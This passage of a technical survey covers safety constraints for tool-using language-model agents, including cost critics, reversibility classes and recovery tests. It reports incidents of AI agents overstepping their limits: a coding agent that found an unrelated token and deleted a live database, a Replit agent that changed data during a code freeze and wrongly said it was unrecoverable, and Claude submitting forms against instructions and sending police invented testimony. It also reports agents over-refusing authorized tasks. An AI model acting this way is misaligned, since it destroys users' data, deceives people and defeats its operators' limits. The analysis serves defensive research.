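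Wang tested how much the tools matter by changing their interface while keeping the tasks, data, failures and models the same. Across three families of language models, interfaces that handled side effects explicitly reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points and unsafe changes by 50.0 points. Checking the result afterward reduced incorrect final reports by 27.8 points, although this benefit varied widely between models. The results show that developers can prevent some harm without retraining the agent, but they don't measure how often such problems occur in ordinary use, because Wang introduced the failures deliberately.

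An agent can also gather more information before it acts. Suppose 30 of 100 idle disks that look alike are shared, and their owners have tagged 24 of those 30 as shared. An agent that deletes disks without reading the tags destroys shared data in 30% of its deletions. If it reads the tags and deletes only the 76 untagged disks, the rate falls to 6 in 76, or about 8%. A cost limit would therefore encourage the agent to read tags. But a critic could not distinguish the six untagged shared disks from the 70 unused ones without other information, such as a log of past attachments.

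### What a model knows before it acts

Text has one major advantage over a collision sensor, which is that it can describe an action's effects before anyone takes the action. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* that in common driving benchmarks, the cost signal for a collision appears only when the car hits something. A language agent can read in a tool's documentation that deletion is permanent before any agent has deleted anything. It may also know this from its original training.

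Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found that models have a great deal of knowledge about risks. When the researchers described situations in general terms, such as an agent freeing up space on a nearly full disk by deleting files without checking whether they were important, nine models recognized the danger in more than 98% of cases.

This result slightly overstates the model's ability because "yes" was the correct answer to every question, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The descriptions also made the risks easier to recognize by stating what the agent had neglected to do. Even so, text can reveal a danger before the agent acts, while a robot's bumper detects a wall only on contact.

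Documentation is better at conveying how bad a mistake could be than how likely it is. A warning that deletion is permanent applies equally to an abandoned disk and a shared one. A critic could use the documentation to judge the possible damage, but would need information from the account to estimate the probability of a mistake.

### From knowing to avoiding

Tang and colleagues used the same 328 cases to test whether models avoid the risks they can recognize. In the recognition test, a model read the full record of an agent's risky attempt and had to classify it as risky or not. In the avoidance test, the model took over just before the risky action and continued the task. The model passed only if a model judge gave its actions the highest safety score.

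The average pass rate fell from 99.3% for general knowledge to 78.2% for recognition and 13.3% for avoidance. Every case started at a point where another agent had gone wrong, so the 13.3% doesn't measure how often agents normally act safely. The gap between recognition and avoidance wasn't clearly related to general ability, but the newest model tested was DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, so current agents may do better.

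The researchers then added a verifier, a second copy of the same model that critiqued each proposed action and told the agent to try again if it found a risk. Before the verifier read the action, another step summarized the situation in general terms. In one example, the verifier questioned the date range of some financial data when it had no summary, but with the summary it focused on the agent being about to send sensitive data without the user's consent.

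| Setup, average of eight models | Fully safe attempts | Helpfulness, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions only | 14.0% | 0.7 |
| With safety guidelines | 45.3% | 1.2 |
| With verifier and summary | 69.3% | 1.2 |

The share of attempts that were not fully safe fell from 86.0% to 30.7%, a reduction of about 64%. Tang and colleagues describe this as a 55.3% reduction in risky actions, but 55.3 is the increase in fully safe attempts in percentage points. Most of the benefit came from a single round of criticism.

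The result supports using a separate critic even when it has no more information than the agent. For example, the critic could detect that the storage agent hasn't checked whether a disk is shared.

### Matched tasks with different permissions

In *AGENTBOUNDARY*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) built groups of four tasks around the same tools and workflow to separate good judgment from general caution. They varied whether a task looked risky and whether the agent had permission to take the crucial action. Evidence about permission could emerge while the agent worked, so the tasks mainly test whether agents use available facts rather than how they handle missing ones.

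In a storage version, an authorized task might ask the agent to wipe a disk labeled "payroll" when a record shows that its owner approved the deletion. A forbidden task might ask for a routine cleanup of a disk when a tag shows that the finance team still shares it. A good agent would wipe the first disk and keep the second.

| Model | Completed tasks that looked risky but were authorized | Stayed safe on tasks that looked routine but were forbidden |
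|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The uncensored version of Qwen completed more than twice as many of the authorized tasks as the standard version, so the standard version probably failed many of them through caution rather than lack of ability. The uncensored version was also much less safe on the forbidden tasks.

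Yang and colleagues trained another model to revise an agent's reasoning just before each action. Across ten systems, the revisions raised completion of authorized tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safety on forbidden tasks by 5.4 points. With GPT-5.5, completion rose to 57.8% and safety on forbidden tasks stayed at 99.5%, but safety across all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. Much of the apparent conflict between safety and usefulness therefore came from how the agents used evidence they already had.

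Yang and colleagues also write their goal as a constrained problem, to complete as many authorized tasks as possible while keeping the rate of unsafe actions below a limit. However, they trained their reasoning model on examples of corrected reasoning instead of using a multiplier.

### Safe words and unsafe calls

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation also avoid harmful tool calls. They tested six models in areas such as medicine, finance and law. Most of the tests were requests for data that the agent shouldn't access, often made using a known technique for getting around safety training. They scored the final answer and the tool calls separately.

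All six models sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused the request in their text. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the model to verify that each action was authorized. When the instructions encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden call in 79% of the cases in which its final answer was a refusal (211 of 266), compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

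Some models may have made a call and refused only after the result showed that the data was sensitive. Refusing then would be reasonable in a conversation, but it is too late if the call deletes a shared disk. A cost model that scores only the final answer, like those in the chatbot experiments, could therefore give a harmful attempt a perfect score.

The models also differed in how often they called tools. With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of cases, compared with 21% to 33% for the others, but it made no tool calls at all in 74% of cases. In cases with at least one call, each model behaved safely only 11% to 24% of the time.

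Blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data, but it had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted those calls. The test could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 percentage points. None of the models was trained on the blocks, so the result doesn't rule out that models could learn from them through training.

### Where the cost labels come from

To train a cost critic, a developer needs examples labeled with how much harm occurred. The developer can produce these labels by checking the final state of the system, applying rules to tool names and arguments, or asking a model judge. The three methods would label the shared disks differently.

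Suppose an agent deletes 100 idle disks that look alike, 30 of which are shared. It asks the user before each deletion, and the user always says yes.

| Source of the label | Harmful deletions counted | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the final state | 30 | Harm outside the sandbox or after the check |
| Rule that any deletion is harmful | 100 | The fact that 70 deletions did no damage |
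| Rule that a confirmed deletion is safe | 0 | The user's ignorance of the finance team |
| Model judge that reads only the text | Depends on the judge | Any difference that the text doesn't show |

Checking the final state gives the right answer because the developer built the sandbox and knows which disks are shared. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) uses this approach, with programs to set up each test's starting state and a script to check the outcome for violations.

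However, the labels are noisy for individual attempts. A reckless agent has a 70% chance of deleting an unused disk and receiving a cost of zero, so detecting this bad habit during training takes many attempts. A state check can also miss actions that mainly affect people. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, classify sending an email as irreversible because the recipients may have read it, even though the mailbox only gains one message.

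Rules take less compute and produce the same result every time. Cartagena and Teixeira used them to identify forbidden calls, and the rules wrongly flagged 3.8% of attempts at legitimate tasks. The rate was 14.2% for DeepSeek, which made more calls than it needed. In one case, it had found the setting the user wanted but then requested the entire configuration, which triggered a rule against exposing secrets.

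Cartagena and Teixeira also note that rules for individual calls can miss a harmful sequence of harmless-looking calls. For example, one call might remove the "shared" tag from a disk and another might start a cleanup program that deletes untagged disks. A rule that looks for delete commands wouldn't flag either call.

Better information from tool suppliers would help, but the current standard provides little of it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 tools in the official registry of the Model Context Protocol. Labels such as "read-only" and "destructive" were common but broad, and they could not fully express any of the properties needed to recover safely from a failed workflow. A "destructive" label would be correct for both disks, so it would not distinguish them.

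A model judge can consider context that a rule ignores, such as an earlier email saying that finance needs the disk until June. But its judgment may be unreliable, and a consistent error would shift the limit that training enforces, as it did in Han's experiments. In Yang and colleagues' validation, human and automatic safety scores were within one point of each other in 96.7% of comparisons. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the scale runs only from 0 to 3 and the pass mark is 2, so a human score of 1 (a fail) and an automatic score of 2 (a pass) would count as agreement.

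It is probably best to use state checks wherever a sandbox allows them, and judges only for harms that a program can't measure. Rules can penalize an agent for skipping sensible precautions.

### Effect labels and unfamiliar tools

An agent also has to apply what it learns to tools it wasn't trained on. Kovalenko and Redchych built a simulated office in which each tool has a declared effect. A tool may compute, read data, make a change that can be corrected, or do something irreversible. The agent must get the user's confirmation before an irreversible action, avoid repeating actions such as sending an email, and read data before changing it. A program replays the agent's tool calls to check whether it followed these rules, without using a model as a judge.

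Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate correct examples, and its success rate on familiar kinds of office tasks rose from 53% to 99%. They then tested it in an online shop with tools it had not been trained to use.

| Version | Shop tasks completed | Irreversible calls without confirmation, 547 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.4% | 7 |
| Trained on office tasks | 82.6% | 24 |
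| Trained with effect labels in tool descriptions | 83.9% | 19 |

Training made the model more successful in the shop but less careful. It had learned to ask before using particular office tools, and this habit only partly carried over to buying, canceling and refunding. For the third version, Kovalenko and Redchych added each tool's effect to its description and varied the office tools' names in a third of the simulated examples. This helped a little, but the model still made more unconfirmed calls than before any training. Training on requests that none of the available tools could satisfy raised the number of unconfirmed calls to 64.

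The same pattern appeared in three other small models. All four had at most 4 billion parameters and learned from examples, so larger models trained with constrained reinforcement learning might generalize better. Still, developers who test only with familiar tools could miss unsafe behavior. An agent that always asks before calling delete_volume may not ask before calling release_storage, even if both erase the shared disk.

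Kovalenko and Redchych suggest using their checker as a reward for reinforcement learning. It could equally supply a cost, though the simulated user would still approve any proposal it recognizes, including one to act on the wrong item.

### Learning from a single warning

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested how much an agent can learn from labels that contain almost no information. After each step, the agent learned only whether its action had been dangerous, not why or how dangerous it was. It then used its experience to rewrite a short list of instructions for itself, while the model's parameters stayed fixed.

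The agent usually found safe behavior after 5 to 15 attempts, in both simple grid puzzles and text scenarios such as a database migration. In one puzzle, it worked out that pushing a box from the north was dangerous but pushing it from the west was safe. Ordinary reinforcement learning would probably need far more attempts, because it starts without a language model's general knowledge.

The separate danger signal was essential. When the agent reflected only on its reward, its behavior sometimes got worse. In a boat-racing puzzle, one model began with the safe route, but after reflecting it switched to exploiting the visible reward, which lowered its true score from 20 to −10. This supports the basic argument for measuring harm separately from reward.

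Gallego also added false alarms to half of the safe steps. Performance fell by only 15% on average, but by 59% in the most sensitive puzzle. The agent coped partly by ignoring warnings that didn't recur in the same situation.

That strategy could be dangerous when the agent can't see a relevant fact. If 30% of disks that look alike are shared, warnings after deletions will seem random, and the agent may dismiss real losses as noise. It could also stop deleting anything. Gallego didn't test missed dangers or delayed warnings, and the warnings came from a program that knew the true objective. A real monitor might not detect the loss until the finance team looked for its disk at the end of the quarter.

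### Scores that don't give advance warning

A more informative signal would rise as danger approached. Graded danger scores helped Tayal and Nambi's robots in some settings. Tetteh and Fleming tried a similar idea with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description. They used it to score images of a simulated car against sentences about safe driving and about imminent crashes. The safe-driving score increased the reward, while the average crash score helped update the multiplier.

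In the hardest driving setting, the share of attempts whose cost was more than four times the limit fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. It rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest setting and barely changed in the middle one. Part of the improvement in the hardest setting may have come from driving less, since the share of attempts with no cost but very little reward rose from 5.2% to 28.6%.

The crash scores can't explain the improvement, because they had almost no effect on the multiplier. In a separate racing simulation, the average crash score was 0.624. The update subtracted a reference level of 0.5 and multiplied the difference by 0.01, giving an adjustment of about 0.001, while the typical gap between the actual cost and the limit across the recorded training runs was about 15.

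The scores also failed to predict collisions in the racing simulation. Tetteh and Fleming checked whether the scores were higher in the 1 to 40 steps before contact than at other times. A score with no predictive value would be higher before contact in half of the comparisons. Every CLIP score was higher in fewer than half, so the scores tended to be lower before a collision. They didn't repeat this test in the driving simulation where safety had improved.

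Training in this system averaged the crash scores over whole attempts before updating the multiplier, which would have erased the timing of even a perfect warning. A developer who uses a judge to score tool calls could make the same mistake. If the judge detects danger just before the agent deletes the shared disk, that score has to affect the deletion or the steps leading to it. Tetteh and Fleming's results also show that a drop in harm doesn't prove that a critic can foresee harm, so developers need to test that ability directly before using the critic as a run-time check.

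### Simulated replies and ToolEmu

ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets developers test agents without building working tools. When an agent calls a tool, another language model generates the reply. The system includes 144 test cases and 311 imaginary tools for purposes such as banking, health records and traffic control. Bonagiri and colleagues used it for their experiments on quitting, and Tang and colleagues for their tests of risk knowledge.

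ToolEmu made rare and dangerous situations easier to test. Its instructions are harmless but leave out important details, and the model that simulates the tools can create circumstances in which a careless assumption causes harm. But a simulated account has no definite facts beyond what the model has written. The model may write that a disk is shared only when the agent checks, so if the agent deletes the disk without checking, nobody can find out whether it was shared.

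Evidence on ToolEmu's accuracy is mixed. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, report that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified proved to be real risks. According to Cartagena and Teixeira, its safety judge agreed only moderately with people, with a kappa score of 0.478, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

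Later simulators address some of these problems. *Gecko* (2026) records the effects of earlier calls so that new replies are less likely to contradict them. A model judge recognized 91.3% of successful tasks from Gecko's simulated replies, compared with 96.7% from real ones. It recognized 87.5% of failures in both cases. The judge was assessing whether tasks succeeded, and harm could be harder to recognize.

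*MCP-Persona* (2026) replaces invented replies with simulated tools written in code. It checks these tools against 50 real interactions with Lark, a workplace app. A basic version scored 53.3% on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, partly because it rejected valid requests over restrictions that didn't exist. The paper's own method did significantly better. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests language models as simulators, using answers that programs have verified.

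Many newer systems run real software instead. *AgentCanary* (2026) gives agents a working Linux system and controlled substitutes for outside services such as email and banking. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) describes a compromise in which simulated tools change a real database. It notes that building such tools usually takes substantial manual work, which helps explain why invented replies are still used, as they were in 2026 when Yang and colleagues followed ToolEmu's approach.

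A database is a clear improvement for the shared disk, because the disk's ownership is fixed before the agent starts and a program can check it afterward. The developer still has to decide how many disks are shared, and a critic will learn that frequency. Suppose half the idle disks in the sandbox are shared, compared with 1% in real accounts. If the critic estimates an 80% chance that a disk is shared, based on some suspicious clues, the odds are 4 to 1. Correcting for the real frequency divides those odds by 99, which gives a probability of about 4%. Without that correction, the agent would refuse to delete many disks that nobody needs.

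## Irreversible actions, recovery tests and real losses

A wrong estimate does less harm if somebody can reverse the mistake. Suppose the storage agent deletes the disk that the finance team uses once a quarter. If the cloud provider keeps deleted disks for 100 days, the team will notice the loss in time to recover the accounts. If the provider keeps them for only two days, the team will probably notice too late, because there is only about a 2% chance that it will need the disk within those two days.

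### When an action is reversible

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the action itself, what state was saved beforehand, and when someone tries to recover it. The same delete command can therefore be reversible in one case and irreversible in another.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. A complete record of the earlier state must exist. The person or agent responsible must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state, a condition that an email can fail within seconds.

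Many actions fall between reversible and permanent. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) call an action compensable if it can't be undone exactly but a further action, such as canceling a ticket for a fee, leads to an acceptable result. They point out that a better planner can't unsend an email or reverse a settled payment. For such actions, the only remaining improvements are changing the tools, for example to make deletions recoverable, and leaving irreversible steps until last.

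### Early measures of lost options

Earlier researchers measured reversibility in small simulated worlds. Relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the states an agent can still reach with those it could have reached by doing nothing. The penalty is

D = (1/N) Σ max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x))

where s is the current state, b is the state that inaction would have produced, and the sum covers all N possible states x. R(s, x) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from s to x.

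Suppose an account can have two disks, each either present or deleted, so there are four possible states. If the agent deletes one disk without a backup, the two states that include it become unreachable, and the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. With a backup, all four states remain reachable and the penalty is zero. This measure needs no list of forbidden actions. In this simple form, however, the penalty for deleting an empty disk is also 0.5, because the measure counts lost options whether or not anyone wants them.

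*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) estimates reversibility by training a model to guess which of two observations from a recording came first. If whole vases always come before broken ones, the order is easy to guess, which suggests that breaking a vase is irreversible. An open door may come before or after a closed one, so the order is hard to guess and the change is probably reversible.

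Records of office software could mislead such a model. People usually restore a deleted disk only if they need it, so most recoverable deletions would look permanent. The records also wouldn't show that a retention rule had recently expired.

### Five classes of recovery

Waghmare and Sufi instead write the recovery assumptions down. They sort 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers into five classes.

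| Class | What recovery requires | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | 333 | Act |
| R1, restorable | Saved state that meets all three conditions | 31 | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | 18 | Ask, or use a preapproved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask each time |
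| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | 115 | Act only with explicit authorization |

A tool's class can depend on its arguments, and a call the system doesn't recognize counts as R4. A developer can move a call from a higher class to R1 by arranging a backup. If the backup fails, the call returns to its original class before it runs. For the storage agent, deletion could therefore become routine only after the system had confirmed a usable copy of the disk.

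The labels need more checking. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI assistance. Sufi, the only reviewer, rated 148 tools, mostly by approving AI suggestions in batches. Only 75 of his ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the rest were more cautious. The system also passed all 738 of its rule checks, which shows that the software works as designed, but the checks can't show whether the classes are correct because the expected answers came from the same rules.

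### What an undo command restores

The recovery experiments are stronger evidence, because Waghmare and Sufi carried out actions and tried to reverse them. In one set, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. Merging the changes kept the colleague's change. When both had edited the same line, the merge made no change and left the decision to a person.

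The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table returned the database to exactly its starting state but destroyed the new row. A checker that only compared the final state with the starting state would have recorded a perfect recovery. A cost function that gives credit for recovery therefore has to count any later work that the recovery destroys.

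Small differences in the environment also changed the results. An agent that closes a browser tab may discard an unsaved draft. Reopening the tab restored plain text in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored a draft from a rich-text editor. In Git, the documented way to undo a commit worked in ordinary cases but lost the record of a merge in progress. A critic trained on the ordinary cases would probably be overconfident about undoing a commit during a merge.

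Some systems save the earlier state automatically. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes snapshots of an agent's local files and running programs and records how to reverse the agent's changes to remote services. For a supported database, it also keeps the original values of every row the agent changes. Restoring only the local files could leave a report that no longer agrees with the database. The system can't recall a message that someone has already read. State management made administration tasks take only 1% to 3% longer.

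### Which calls would need approval

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their classes to 2,158 recorded attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two benchmarks to see which calls their system would have paused for approval. In 29 attempts, an attacker had succeeded and the researchers could link the success to a particular action. Their system would have paused all 29. A simpler rule that let the agent read freely but paused it when it tried to change something would have paused 18 of them.

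The difference comes entirely from the system's assumption that once an agent has read data, its visits to unapproved addresses may be leaks. A visit can look like ordinary reading yet leak data contained in the address. Without that assumption, the system also catches only 18 of the 29. The result is a good argument for checking where information can go, but it isn't evidence that the five classes stop more attacks in general.

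The added protection increased the number of approvals across 1,209 harmless attempts by only nine, from 1,895 to 1,904. But both totals are high, at about 1.6 approvals per attempt. The agent had originally succeeded in 770 of the harmless attempts, and only 119 of those would have finished without a request for approval. Since the calls had already run, the test couldn't show whether users would have refused the dangerous ones or approved them out of habit.

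### Scoring an undo path

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the steps that would undo a tool call to calculate how recoverable the call is. A person first writes down which tools reverse which others and how much each reversal loses. Before a call runs, the system searches these entries for a complete undo path and checks the path's conditions against the current database.

| Kind of undo step | Score |
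|---|---|
| Exact reversal | w |
| Reversal that works only under a stated condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| No reversal, or an effect on the outside world | 0 |

Here w is the person's confidence in the entry, from 0 to 1. A path's score is the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the call if the path's score is below 0.80.

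Suppose an agent changes a seat, which it can change back exactly, and buys baggage, which it can cancel for a 10% fee. With confidence weights of 1 and 0.95, the steps score 1 and 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the path scores 0.855 and passes. If the agent also sends a message to an outside company, the path's score falls to zero.

Using the lowest step score as the overall score prevents several easy reversals from hiding an impossible one, but it also ignores accumulated losses. Thirty cancellations that each lose 10% still score 0.855, the same as a single one, while an ordinary cost limit would count all thirty fees.

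Kang, Cho and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, with six language models as agents. They compared it with a version of InferAct, in which a model judge reviews each proposed change. On the airline tasks, all six agents earned more reward with POLAR than with the judge, but in each of the other two domains, five of the six earned less. Here are the results for two of the agents, where 1 would mean success on every task.

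| Agent and domain | No check | Model judge | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 0.351 | 0.393 | 0.462 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, airline | 0.527 | 0.423 | 0.453 |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.113 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, retail | 0.455 | 0.401 | 0.213 |

A plausible explanation for the retail losses is that POLAR measures whether an action is irreversible, but not whether it is unwanted. It blocked GPT-OSS-120B 150 times when the model tried to process a return, although customers are often entitled to return a product.

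Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search for undo paths. A version that accepted only exact reversals found none for the airline's tools, so it blocked almost every change. It raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system, each measured against its own set of unchecked runs. A weak agent may do better on these tasks if something stops it from changing bookings. The benchmark measured finished tasks rather than harm, so the experiment can't show whether POLAR or the judge prevented more damage.

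With POLAR, an administrator can see the exact entry that caused a refusal and correct it, which is a practical advantage over a judge. But if whoever wrote the entries forgot an outside effect, the system may approve a call that nobody can undo.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When the agent hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

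The agent had no credential for this, so it searched for one and found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created it to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, its cloud provider. The agent then sent a single volumeDelete request. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but its API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the request also deleted the volume's backups, or at least made them look unavailable to the customer. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars.

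Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, and it later recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) includes Crane's April 27 message confirming the recovery. The data was recoverable all along, but for more than 30 hours neither Crane nor, apparently, Railway could be sure of that.

Crane wrote that Railway didn't let customers restrict what a token could do, but Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed and that the steps for creating a token didn't make it clear which one to choose. In either case, a token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent tried to do.

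A learned cost might well have caught this deletion because, unlike the deletion of the finance team's disk, it came with obvious warnings in the text. Nobody had asked for a deletion, the token came from an unrelated file, and the command named a destructive operation. A risk critic trained on similar cases should give that combination a high score. But written instructions not to take destructive actions without a request hadn't stopped the agent, so relying on the critic alone would be unwise.

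People make the same mistake. On April 13, eleven days before the agent's deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command, as antjanlaban reported in *Postgress volume lost* (2026). The post doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. The company therefore knew about this gap before the agent deleted its volume.

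After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API. Crane had alerted the company within 10 minutes, so the delay would have reduced a 30-hour crisis to a brief outage. The new rule caused a minor problem when one user saw deleted volumes still listed, assumed the command had failed and kept repeating it, as meirelon explained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. An agent could make the same error and then look for a more forceful way to delete the data. A tool that delays deletion should therefore state in its reply that the deletion is pending.

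### Other losses and unintended actions

In an earlier, similar case from July 2025 that received wide attention, software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database during a code freeze, despite instructions not to change anything. The agent also told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded. An agent's estimate of whether an action is reversible can thus be wrong in either direction, and users who trust it may give up on data they could recover.

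More recent cases involve actions that send something out instead of deleting it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, among other unintended actions, with effects that Anthropic described as minimal. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page (Search Engine Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

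Claude Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. In the tip, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, so a 48-hour undo period would have expired by then.

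A State Department spokesman said Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 visa applications, NDTV Profit reported in *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The department didn't process them because they were all incomplete. In both cases, the recipient's checks limited the harm.

A learned cost function could probably recognize invented testimony on a police website. It would have more trouble with the case where the agent expected a confirmation page, because a button that submits a form may look exactly like one that leads to another page. A sandbox without access to live websites would have prevented both incidents, and Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

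In October 2026, the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge* because the edited episodes had disappeared. The cause is disputed. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, in Tom's Hardware, cites anonymous sources in the newspaper Aftonbladet who blamed an AI agent with access to the production company's server. TV4 blamed human error. *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, in The Insider, reports that the channel first described a technical fault and that its program director later denied that an agent had acted on its own. Both sides agree that the raw footage survived and that the backup failed, and a working backup would have saved the season whoever deleted it.

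| Case | Warning signs before the action | What could have prevented or reversed the harm |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | An unrequested deletion, using a token from an unrelated file | A narrower token, or delayed deletion |
| Replit | A change during a code freeze | Read-only access to the live database |
| Forms submitted too early | Possibly none | No access to live websites |
| Police tip | Invented testimony | No access to live websites, or approval before submission |
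| *The Challenge* | Unknown | A working backup |

### What incident reports can't show

None of these reports gives a rate of harm. The rate for the 20 visa applications would be 2% if they came from 1,000 attempts at similar tasks, but 0.002% if they came from a million. To check whether an agent stays within a limit of one loss per thousand tasks, a developer needs the number of tasks as well as the number of losses.

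Public reports are also a poor sample. The press is more likely to cover a deletion that brings down a business than one that somebody reverses in five minutes, and nobody reports a loss they haven't noticed. Some dramatic stories are also impossible to check. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes how Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but the only source is a Reddit post that its author has since removed.

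When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That may be true, but a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what led to the action. Crane's question also assumed that the agent had done something wrong. A log of the agent's tool calls and the text it had read would be better evidence of the cause.

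Records can also become outdated. The OECD incident database entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that reports significant data loss but doesn't mention the recovery. A cost critic trained on such summaries would learn the wrong outcome for one of the best-known cases. The entries are more useful as ideas for sandbox tests. For example, a developer could leave a token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and count how often the agent uses it.

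### Payments

Payments need separate treatment because restoring the payer's records doesn't bring the money back. After PocketOS restored its old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database, but Stripe, its payment processor, was still billing them. The rollback also left Stripe's records intact, which helped Crane reconstruct lost bookings.

How easily someone can reverse a payment depends on its stage. With a card, the bank usually sets the money aside first and the merchant collects it later. Until the merchant collects it, the merchant can cancel the charge. After that, a refund is a new payment back to the customer, and it usually requires the recipient's cooperation or a successful dispute. Zhai and colleagues accordingly class a settled transaction as irreversible and a cancelable booking as compensable. Under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, a refund that depends on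 the recipient can't count as exact restoration. They also warn that the availability of a refund command doesn't prove that the remaining costs are small.

Spending caps limit the size of a loss. The payment agent described earlier sends $2,000 to the wrong recipient in 0.1% of its runs, for an average loss of $2 per run. A cap of $100 per payment would reduce the worst single mistake to $100, but the agent could still make 20 such payments in a row. A cap on total spending would limit the combined loss. The payment system has to reserve the money as soon as it approves each payment, because otherwise two agents could both spend the same remaining $100.

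A cap on payment size gives a far stronger guarantee than a learned limit on average cost, and it holds even if the agent's training failed completely. But it doesn't check whether a payment is correct, so a $100 cap allows an $80 payment to a fraudster and blocks a correct $120 payment.

Before an agent pays, the user can sign a digital authorization stating what it may buy, from whom, for how much and until when. The payment service rejects any request that doesn't match, so it would block a payment to somebody else even if a malicious web page had caused the agent to request it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, calls these signed authorizations "mandates". One type records the user's instructions in advance, and another records approval of a particular basket at a particular price.

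A signed statement protects the user more when it is more specific. Signing for a specific pair of shoes at $90 leaves the agent little room for error, while signing for "running shoes under $200" lets it choose a dishonest shop. A signature also proves only that the user approved the payment, and they may not have understood it. In the Bitcoin example from Bonagiri and colleagues, where a note contained two addresses, the user could have signed for the wrong one.

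A lost reply is especially risky with payments, because an agent that repeats the request may pay twice, and no critic could reliably detect this risk from the text. Many payment services prevent double payments by letting the sender attach a unique key to each request. If the request arrives again with the same key, the service returns the original result without making another payment.

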